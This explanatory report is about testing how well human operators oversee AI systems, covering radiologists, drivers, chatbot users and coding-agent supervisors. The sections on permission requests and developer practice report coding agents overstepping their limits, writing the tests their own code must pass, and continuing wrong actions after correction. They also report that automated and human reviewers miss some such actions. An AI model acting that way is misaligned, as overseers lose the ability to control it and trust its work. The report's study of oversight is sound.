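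Yu and colleagues found no reliable relationship between radiologists' skill without AI and how much they gained from using it, so a hospital may not be able to identify who will benefit most by testing its radiologists without the software. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, they found a strong and highly significant link, but luck can produce such a link. A radiologist who is unlucky on one set of cases looks weak. When she reads the same cases again with AI, her luck will probably be more ordinary, and the change looks like a benefit of the AI. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the link was no longer significant.

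The unaided test is still worth running because it can help to find the less accurate radiologists. Those who were inaccurate without the software were mostly inaccurate with it too. When Yu and colleagues grouped readings by the radiologist's unaided error, the average error with AI rose from 8 points in the best group to 15 in the worst. But the unaided test can't show how the AI affects each radiologist's accuracy. For that, Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the actual software, on cases that represent the hospital's patients.

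Results outside medicine also support direct measurement. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants classified 40 items with or without advice from an AI. Those who scored well in training generally scored well in the real task. Each extra year of age was associated with a small but significant drop in score. Scores also varied with the form of the advice. Participants with no AI advice averaged 78%, those who saw only the AI's decision averaged 79%, and those who also saw an explanation of its confidence averaged 82.5%.

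Meta-analyses differ on whether the type of participant affects how much people benefit from AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found no significant difference between types of participant. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of work with AI, finds that crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) benefit less than other participants. A job title may still show that someone has the basic training, but none of these studies supports using it to measure how well that person will work with a particular AI system.

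### Drivers taking back control

For a driver, the ability that matters is often speed of response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control after a warning or a critical event, measured up to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies supplied 520 average times, nearly all from driving simulators.

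Those averages differ enormously. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Drivers who received a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Nobody should conclude that the second group was incapable of acting sooner. People tend to use the time they have, as an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, also suggests:

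| Time budget | Average take-over time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Take-over time depends on both how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they feel they need to. The average from a test without urgency is therefore a poor estimate of their ability, while results from urgent tests are little help in predicting how they will behave on a quiet road.

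Every average in the table is about half the time budget or less. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation by two of the meta-analysis researchers, warns that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. Response times have a long tail on the slow side. In the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for response times, this ratio equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the logarithms, so σ is about 0.48. With a mean of 3 seconds, half of the drivers would then respond within 2.7 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.9 seconds and one in 100 more than 8.2 seconds. These figures only illustrate the shape of the curve, and real drivers may have a fatter tail.

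Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together. Conditions that slow the average driver, such as holding a phone, also tend to make drivers differ more from each other. A manufacturer that tests attentive drivers and then adds a fixed margin for distraction will probably allow too little time for the slowest drivers.

Age was a weak guide here too. Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways and found no consistent effect of age on average take-over time. In a separate model that Gold, Happee and Bengler built from six simulator experiments, age played only a minor role. Experience of the task itself did matter. Drivers who had already been through one take-over in the experiment were faster at the next, but that is a different kind of practice from years of ordinary driving.

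The finding about age has limits. An age group can have a normal average and still contain more of the very slow drivers, and many of the studies had only about 20 participants, too few to show whether one does. The meta-analysis also measured how soon drivers acted, not how well, so a driver who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane would have a good take-over time.

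Earlier reviewers of this literature arrived at different time budgets. One pair considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another group thought 10 seconds seemed adequate. Each figure came from a narrative review of fewer than 20 studies.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Unlike radiologists and licensed drivers, people who ask a chatbot for medical advice don't have to pass an examination first. The safety of that advice depends on whether they describe their symptoms properly and recognise the right suggestion. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling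 an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. Some participants used one of three language models, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

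The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Relevant conditions in the user's final answer, on average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| None (control group) | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

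The first loss came from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The second loss came when users had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. The table also shows that the three models ranked differently when tested alone than in conversation with users. Command R+ scored lowest alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users' answers contained the fewest correct conditions, though some of these gaps are within the margin of error.

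Users behaved very differently from one another. Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which restricted what the model could offer. One held back information to test the model's suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports similar variety. Of the participants with access to an AI system, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, 27% used it for hints or clarification, and 12% did not use it.

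Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for testing people. They first gave the models 236 medical examination questions on the same conditions, but the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores. They also varied too little to show how a lower-end operator would do. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

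The three models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Newer models may narrow the gap by asking better questions that draw out the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A model that already names a relevant condition 99% of the time when working alone has almost no room to improve on that measure, so any improvement for its users has to come from the conversation.

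### When overriding the AI system adds errors

Testers learn more from an AI system's score when they compare it with the operator's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

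That second average covers two opposite results. The combination of people and AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, both by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design and an equally accurate AI system:

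| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 reviews, people must have replaced at least four of the AI's 73 correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also fixed some of its errors. In the bird task, they must have fixed at least 17 of its 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the operators who most need the AI's help are also the worst at telling when it is wrong.

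Even rare wrongful overrides can cancel out the benefit of the errors an operator corrects, and the tolerable rate falls as AI systems improve. An operator who corrects half of the AI's errors can wrongly override up to 18% of its correct outputs before adding more errors than they fix if the AI is right 73% of the time, but only about 1% if it is right 98% of the time. An operator who reduced errors with an older system may therefore add them with a more accurate one, even if their habits stay the same.

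Later work partly supports this. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI were not more accurate than the AI alone in any of these studies. *AutoAnalysis* finds, like Vaccaro and colleagues, that the strongest predictor of how much AI helps people is whether the person or the AI performs better alone.

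The main challenge comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. Without this feedback, people can hardly learn when to overrule a machine. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31.

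This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but there is still little evidence that feedback solves the problem. None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, and the estimate of 0.3 has an interval that includes zero. Berger and colleagues also say that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A radiologist may never hear about a cancer she missed, and a driver may go a year without a genuine take-over. For these operators, experiments without feedback may be more realistic than experiments with it.

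If some overrides do harm, an operating envelope may need to limit them, as it limits caseload. One way is to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the accuracy of each arrangement and the cost of a radiologist's time. They concluded that most cases should go to the software alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using the software, unless radiologists can learn to combine the software's assessment with their own properly. *AutoAnalysis* also links a division of labour to better results. In the Vaccaro analysis, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

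A milder limit would let operators overrule a confident AI system only if they get a second opinion or have information the system lacks. The radiologists had such information. They could see the patient's clinical history, which the software never received, and seeing it brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

There are good reasons to keep any such limit on overrides narrow. Average accuracy counts every error equally, but the operator may be there to prevent the one error in ten thousand that kills somebody, and preventing it could be worth many needless corrections. It also wouldn't make sense to limit use of the brake pedal in an automated car, or a nurse's power to stop an infusion pump, because waiting for permission would use up the time available to act. A rule strict enough for the weakest operators would also restrain the radiologists, about a fifth of them,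 who were more accurate than the software. Each operator's record of right and wrong overrides, taken from a test with known answers, would be a better basis for deciding how much freedom that operator should have.

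## How working conditions change what an operator can do

A record of someone's right and wrong overrides describes how that person performed under the test conditions. Testers who measure a radiologist on 30 scans in a quiet room at ten in the morning learn little about how she will do at the end of a busy night shift. Her miss rate can depend on how long she has been working, how often the AI system is wrong, how much time she has and what else needs her attention. An operating envelope should state these conditions as well as the kind of operator it covers.

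### Long sessions

People who watch for something rare tend to get worse at noticing it over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Detecting rare targets*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, also warns that time spent on a detection task can affect performance. Much of the early research used brief signals that observers either noticed at once or missed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The early results therefore apply more directly to a driver watching the road than to a radiologist working through a list of images.

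A recent experiment suggests that performance can also fall when people set their own pace. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, runs commands on the user's computer and can ask for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

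The cause of the drop is unclear. The testers may have grown tired, got into the habit of clicking "approve", or come to expect harmless requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study could not compare anyone's early and late performance, and those who reached 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative to asking users. The direction of the result is believable, but manufacturers should not assume that the 5% figure applies to their own operators.

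### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they were also much quicker to decide that a picture contained none. Eye-tracking studies help to explain the effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. CREST adds that they often look straight at a rare target and fail to identify it.

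*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of the effect, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence a searcher wants before answering "present". A change in either can make a searcher miss a target. When targets were rare, searchers wanted more evidence before answering "present". Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change.

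An example shows why they might do this. Suppose that the searchers who missed 7% of common targets also raised a false alarm on 7% of empty pictures (an invented figure). If their miss rate rises to 30% and their sensitivity stays the same, the standard model puts their new false-alarm rate at about 0.8%. For 1,000 bags containing 10 threats, the two criteria give these results on average:

| Criterion | Threats missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
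|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.7 | 69.3 | 70 |
| Strict | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The strict searcher makes far fewer mistakes overall, so the shift makes sense for anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. The shift is dangerous when missing a threat is much worse than opening a bag unnecessarily. Someone who checks an accurate AI system is in a similar position, because most of the outputs that look slightly odd will turn out to be correct. An employer who scores reviewers on overall accuracy would encourage them to let the AI's errors through.

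Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. But the laboratory figures may overstate it. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but few operators get that feedback at work. In one driving experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only with feedback.

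If an AI is nearly always right, nearly all of the feedback its operator receives will confirm that they should have accepted its output, and they may become too ready to accept it. This complicates the argument by Berger and colleagues that people need feedback to learn when to overrule a machine.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses, which people can correct if given the chance. That seems to be true of some tasks, but with realistic X-ray images of luggage, a chance to correct the last answer did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies, including putting two people on the same search and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that raised the detection of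 rare targets was to give people short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it worked by making people's criterion for reporting a target more lenient.

Most of the laboratory comparisons used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of images, but an AI system may be wrong much less often than that. The best evidence about very rare targets comes from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap. Operators would also have less practice at recognising rare mistakes, since an AI system that is wrong in 1% of cases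 may make any particular kind of mistake in only one case in several thousand.

A more accurate AI system can still be safer, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. In 1,000 of the pictures that Wolfe and colleagues used, searchers would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common, but only 3 of 10 when they were rare. The miss rate rose about fourfold while the number of targets fell fiftyfold. If checking an AI system works the same way (and checking a summary or a piece of code may not), improving the AI will still reduce the number of errors that get through, but by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. A claim such as "reviewers catch 90% of errors" therefore needs to include how common errors were when the catch rate was measured.

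### Time pressure and competing demands

People under time pressure tend to concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and overlook the rest. The 737 MAX crews, who had to deal with several alerts at once, are an extreme case. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) cites a more ordinary case from air traffic control. In December 2023, an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and the controller missed an opportunity to land it earlier. The official investigators attributed this to a complex situation and a high workload.

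The incident didn't involve an AI system, and a single case can't show how much workload matters. Larwood and colleagues use it to ask what would happen if the controller had an AI assistant that recommended a new landing order. They say the assistant could make a busy controller's job harder if its recommendation kept changing, was incomprehensible, or took too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller might ignore the assistant or accept its advice without understanding it. On a quiet afternoon, the same controller could have worked through the recommendation and rejected it if it was wrong.

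AI systems can also create the time pressure themselves. A Financial Times column that appeared in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes how AI in war can greatly increase the number of possible targets and cut the time for deciding on each from hours to minutes or even seconds. It also describes a milder version in offices, where people have to review work that AI agents now produce much faster. A company that installs a faster AI system but keeps the same reviewers gives them less time for each decision, even if the written procedure stays the same.

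Competing demands can also use up time that an operator seemed to have to spare. Suppose a nurse needs four minutes to deal with a pump alarm and has ten minutes before the patient comes to harm. A test with one alarm would show that she has six minutes to spare. If three alarms sound together and she takes them in turn, she finishes the third after 12 minutes, even though she has worked at her normal speed.

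### How many systems one operator can supervise

The same problem arises when one person looks after several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, proposed a simple formula for the number of systems one operator can handle, which they called fan-out:

systems per operator = (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 10 seconds, an operator can attend to six other robots before the first needs attention again, for a total of seven. By this calculation, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each intervention can handle only four. If a company tested its fastest operators and set the limit at seven, it would give the slower operator three robots too many.

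Even for the quicker operator, seven is a ceiling that assumes perfect timing. The formula has each robot ask for help exactly when the operator has finished with the last one. In practice, two may ask together and then none for a while, so a queue forms. Standard queueing theory can estimate the effect. Suppose the times are averages that vary at random (each following an exponential distribution), the robots need help independently of one another, and the operator takes them in order. The table shows how often a robot would wait more than 30 seconds before the operator turned to it:

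| Robots per operator | Operator who needs 10 seconds on average | Operator who needs 20 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 2% | 14% |
| 4 | 4% | 27% |
| 7 | 19% | 73% |

With seven robots, the quicker operator is idle about 19% of the time, yet almost one request in five waits more than 30 seconds. A supervisor who looked only at how busy the operator was might conclude there was room for another robot. If no more than 5% of requests may wait longer than 30 seconds, the quicker operator can handle four robots and the slower operator can handle only one.

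The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. If the operator needs five seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, the intervention takes 15 seconds instead of 10, and the limit falls from seven to five before any allowance for queues. The formula also only works if the operator knows when a robot needs help, because a robot that goes wrong without alerting the operator never enters the queue.

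The same arithmetic helps in judging the ratio of driverless cars to remote assistants, the people who advise a car from a distance when it cannot work out what to do. In an invented example, a company has one assistant for every 40 cars, and each request takes a minute. By the formula, each car must then drive for at least 39 minutes between requests, and even at 39 minutes the assistant would be busy all the time. The ratio therefore means little unless the company also discloses how often cars ask for help, how long each request takes and how long a car can safely wait, which may be several minutes if it is parked at the kerb but is less if it is blocking a fire engine.

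Requests may not be independent either. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights in one district and ten of the 40 cars ask for help at once, the last will wait nine minutes. An average over a normal month would not show this, so a company that sets staffing from averages also needs a plan for surges in requests.

For AI agents that work at a computer, the hardest number to find is how long they can be left alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains why the "time horizon" from capability tests is the wrong number to use. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. The paper gives three reasons: the test tasks are tidier than real work, a 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and the time a person would need is a measure of difficulty. An agent might take ten minutes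 to finish a task that would take a person four hours, or it might delete the wrong files in the first ten seconds. People are already supervising several agents at once without a good estimate of how long each can be left alone. By mid-2026, more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were managing three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

### Permission requests from AI agents

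One way to supervise a coding agent is to have it ask for approval before it does anything risky. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed users' declining attention to "approval fatigue". Such high rates could mean that users approve requests without looking at them.

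The approval share cannot prove that by itself, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval:

approval share = (share of requests that are safe × share of those approved) + (share that are dangerous × miss rate)

Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous and users approve every safe one. A user who caught every dangerous request would approve 99% of requests, one who missed half of the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%, and one who never looked would approve 100%. The best and worst users' approval rates would differ by only one percentage point. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

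A reviewer can approve almost everything and still catch most of the bad requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer, which decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from inside the company, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. It also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent had overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. Artificial cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Anthropic's earlier post describes a version of its own automated reviewer that let through 17% of 52 real cases of this kind.

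Rejection rates are also a poor measure of how carefully people review an agent's proposals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Anthropic cites as evidence that they review plans more carefully than single commands. That may well be true, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they can reject a safe one because it isn't what they wanted.

Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, gives much better evidence. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers stopped 6 that the check missed. The doubts about the testers' motivation apply here too, but the gap is so wide that it would probably remain even after a large correction. The comparison applies only to people who approve commands the way these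 testers did. The earlier post describes the automated check as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

The approval share also excludes requests that users have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in that mode. A safety case that assumes the user approves each risky command would be false for those sessions, however carefully the same people read the requests they do see.

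Automated review reduces the number of actions an operator has to judge. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review. With manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused 7, and the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of the refused cases, so only 3 reached a person. An operator can much more easily take 3 requests seriously than 720, and a larger share of the 3 ought to be dangerous, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But the operator can't catch mistakes among the 713 approved actions, and may have lost track of what the agent is doing by the time a request arrives.

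### How developers oversee agents in practice

Permission requests are only part of the supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described their own work, and the researchers did not observe it.

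The developers described four kinds of work. They set limits before the agent started, such as lists of things it must never delete. They planned with it and broke large tasks into small ones. They sometimes watched it work, and they reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick, so a glance or a review at the end was enough.

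Reviewing everything properly took too long, so the developers used shortcuts. Some checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many relied on the code passing its tests, although the agent had sometimes written those tests. They skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd. One gave the same question to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the two agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

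How closely the developers checked the agent's work depended heavily on the task. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Several deferred to the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar, including one who had to trust it about a software library they had never used. Developers are least able to spot errors in unfamiliar work, so testing the same person on familiar code would greatly underestimate the share of errors they miss in unfamiliar code.

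The interviews also suggest that interventions take longer than they first appear to. One developer spent a long time changing a font size because the agent had written the code and the developer had to understand it first. Another found that an agent doing the wrong thing kept doing it after being corrected, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review all of the code again in case the agent had changed something else. All of this adds to the intervention time in the fan-out formula and so reduces the number of agents that one person can supervise.

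Both sides of that formula have probably changed since the interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that their findings come from small tasks and may not apply to longer ones. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had given it a task that would take a person more than an hour. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users give Claude Code more freedom than new users. A developer who could check a ten-line change at a glance in 2025 may now return to several hours' worth of work while two other agents wait.

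## Choosing the test participants

To set a limit for everyone on the rota, a hospital needs to test radiologists who represent the whole group, including the weakest. If it tests only the three who chose the software, it could learn little, even if the test realistically recreates a busy night shift.

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power each have advice on choosing test participants. Aviation regulators expected manufacturers to test with representative pilots, but gave few details on how to select them. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) is meant to fill that gap. It is voluntary guidance, written mostly by the manufacturers' own specialists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of medical devices on human-factors validation. For nuclear control rooms, O'Hara and Wachtel's *Validating Cognitive Support for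 Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems* explains how to test the complete system with real crews.

### Dividing operators into groups

The first step is to list everyone who will operate the system, using rotas and login records as well as the manual. Suppose the night rota for the head-scan sorting software in the earlier example has 40 names: 24 senior radiologists, 10 trainees and 6 temporary staff.

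The next step is to decide which differences between operators could affect the result. The FDA treats two user populations as distinct if their characteristics would probably change how they interact with the device, or if they perform different tasks with it. Children and adults are distinct in this sense, as are health professionals and lay people. Within a population, O'Hara and Wachtel recommend sampling on characteristics that are likely to make performance vary, such as experience. GAMA adds that which characteristics matter depends on what is being tested. For example, pilots' native languages matter when testing cockpit labels, and their height matters when testing whether they can reach a switch.

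Job titles may be the wrong way to group people who supervise an AI system. In a hospital, whether someone has used the software before may matter more than their title. A temporary radiologist may read scans as well as anyone but not know that the software has moved scans that look clear to the bottom of the list.

Some groups of users are hard to accommodate. People who use diabetes devices, for example, may have poor eyesight or numb fingers because of the disease. If a manufacturer chooses not to design for such users, the FDA expects the labelling to explain what abilities a person needs to use the device safely. The same rule would work well for AI systems. Either a group takes part in the test or the operating envelope excludes it, and someone must be able to enforce that exclusion.

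### How easily a random sample misses the weakest

Picking names at random seems fair, but a small random sample can easily contain none of the weakest operators. If a share p of the population belongs to some group, each person picked has a chance of 1 − p of being outside it. The chance that a sample of n people includes at least one member of the group is therefore:

chance of including someone from the group = 1 − (1 − p)^n

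| Participants | Someone from the slowest 10% | Someone from the slowest 5% | Someone from the slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% |
| 29 | 95% | 77% | 25% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

A test with five participants will probably include nobody from the slowest tenth of operators. A test with 15 will probably include at least one, but the chance of including two or more is only 45%, and a single slow operator may perform better than usual during the test. If operators in the slowest tenth fail half the time, and each participant attempts the task once, a test with 15 participants has a 54% chance of showing at least one of those failures.

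These figures hold only if everyone is equally likely to take part, which is optimistic. O'Hara and Wachtel warn against using only volunteers, or crews known to be good. If the slowest tenth of operators are half as likely as their colleagues to volunteer, the chance of having at least one of them among 15 participants falls from 79% to 56%.

### Recruiting weaker operators on purpose

The alternative is to set quotas and look for the people a random sample might miss. GAMA considers experience one of the most important factors in choosing pilots, because newcomers and veterans may make different kinds of error. It recommends including some pilots who are near the minimum flight hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000 hours. It also suggests a mix of captains and first officers and, if practical, people from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language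 backgrounds.

All of this variety has to fit into three to five crews, or six to ten people on an aircraft with two pilots. GAMA's total includes crews from the certification authority, so the number of airline pilots may be even smaller. GAMA recommends more than three crews if the design is especially new, complex or closely connected with other systems.

A test with so few people can reveal a problem without showing which operators are prone to it. If the only newcomer makes an error and also comes from the only airline with a particular checklist, the testers can't tell whether inexperience or the checklist caused it. An experienced captain may also notice an alert before a new first officer does, so the crew passes without the testers learning whether the first officer would have noticed it. GAMA offers a partial solution for tests that concentrate on one pilot. A "confederate", a pilot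 who knows the plan and follows a script, can sit beside each of three to five participants in turn. If the confederate is scripted not to help, the testers can see how each participant copes alone.

Flight hours are only an indirect measure of ability, and many employers can measure it more directly. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a reading test without the software would identify many of the less accurate radiologists. The hospital could give all 40 radiologists a short test of this kind, or preferably two on different days to reduce the effect of luck, and then include several of the lowest scorers in the main trial.

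Testers who deliberately recruit weaker operators have to weight the results by each group's share of the population when they calculate an average. Suppose that 15 of 30 participants come from the weakest tenth of the population and miss 40% of the AI system's errors, while the other 15 come from the rest and miss 15%. The participants' average is 27.5%, but the weaker group is only a tenth of the population, so the estimated miss rate for the whole population is 17.5% if everyone handles the same number of cases. The hospital needs the 17.5% figure to predict how many errors will get through in total, but it should consider the 40% figure when it decides who may work alone at night.

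### Fifteen people in each group

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population, and possibly more for some types of device. A home infusion pump that nurses set up and patients operate would therefore need at least 30. Within each group, the participants should reflect the range of people who will use the device.

A single hospital may have too few staff to do this. The invented night rota, for example, has only 10 trainees and 6 temporary staff. However, the hospital can feasibly test everyone in a group this small, so no current member is missed by chance. A manufacturer that sells to many hospitals cannot feasibly test everyone, but it can recruit from several of them.

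The figure of 15 comes from the 2016 version of the FDA's guidance. The FDA issued the current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the FDA lists three changes: new definitions, a revised section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix on how to structure a report. None concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged, including tests with representative users from each distinct population. The minimum of 15 therefore appears to still apply.

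A companion guidance from May 2026 covers what manufacturers send to the FDA. In the briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials illustrated the guidance with the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, users or labelling, it only has to submit a short summary and a statement that the change does not affect the human-factors assessment.

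The officials stressed that this determines the paperwork and doesn't change how manufacturers should test. A manufacturer should still be careful about making that statement for a system whose errors a doctor has to catch, because a new algorithm can change how often doctors miss those errors even if the interface stays the same.

### People who know too much

Some people are poor participants because they know the system or the test too well. GAMA advises against using a test pilot who helped develop the design, the scenarios or the test plan. The FDA excludes the manufacturer's employees, except in rare cases where all the users are employees, as with specialised service staff. O'Hara and Wachtel also exclude people from the design organisation and anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation.

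The last of these exclusions can rule out everyone in a small group. If a hospital has six temporary radiologists and all of them try out early designs, none can take part in the final test. Testers therefore need to hold back some people from the smallest groups.

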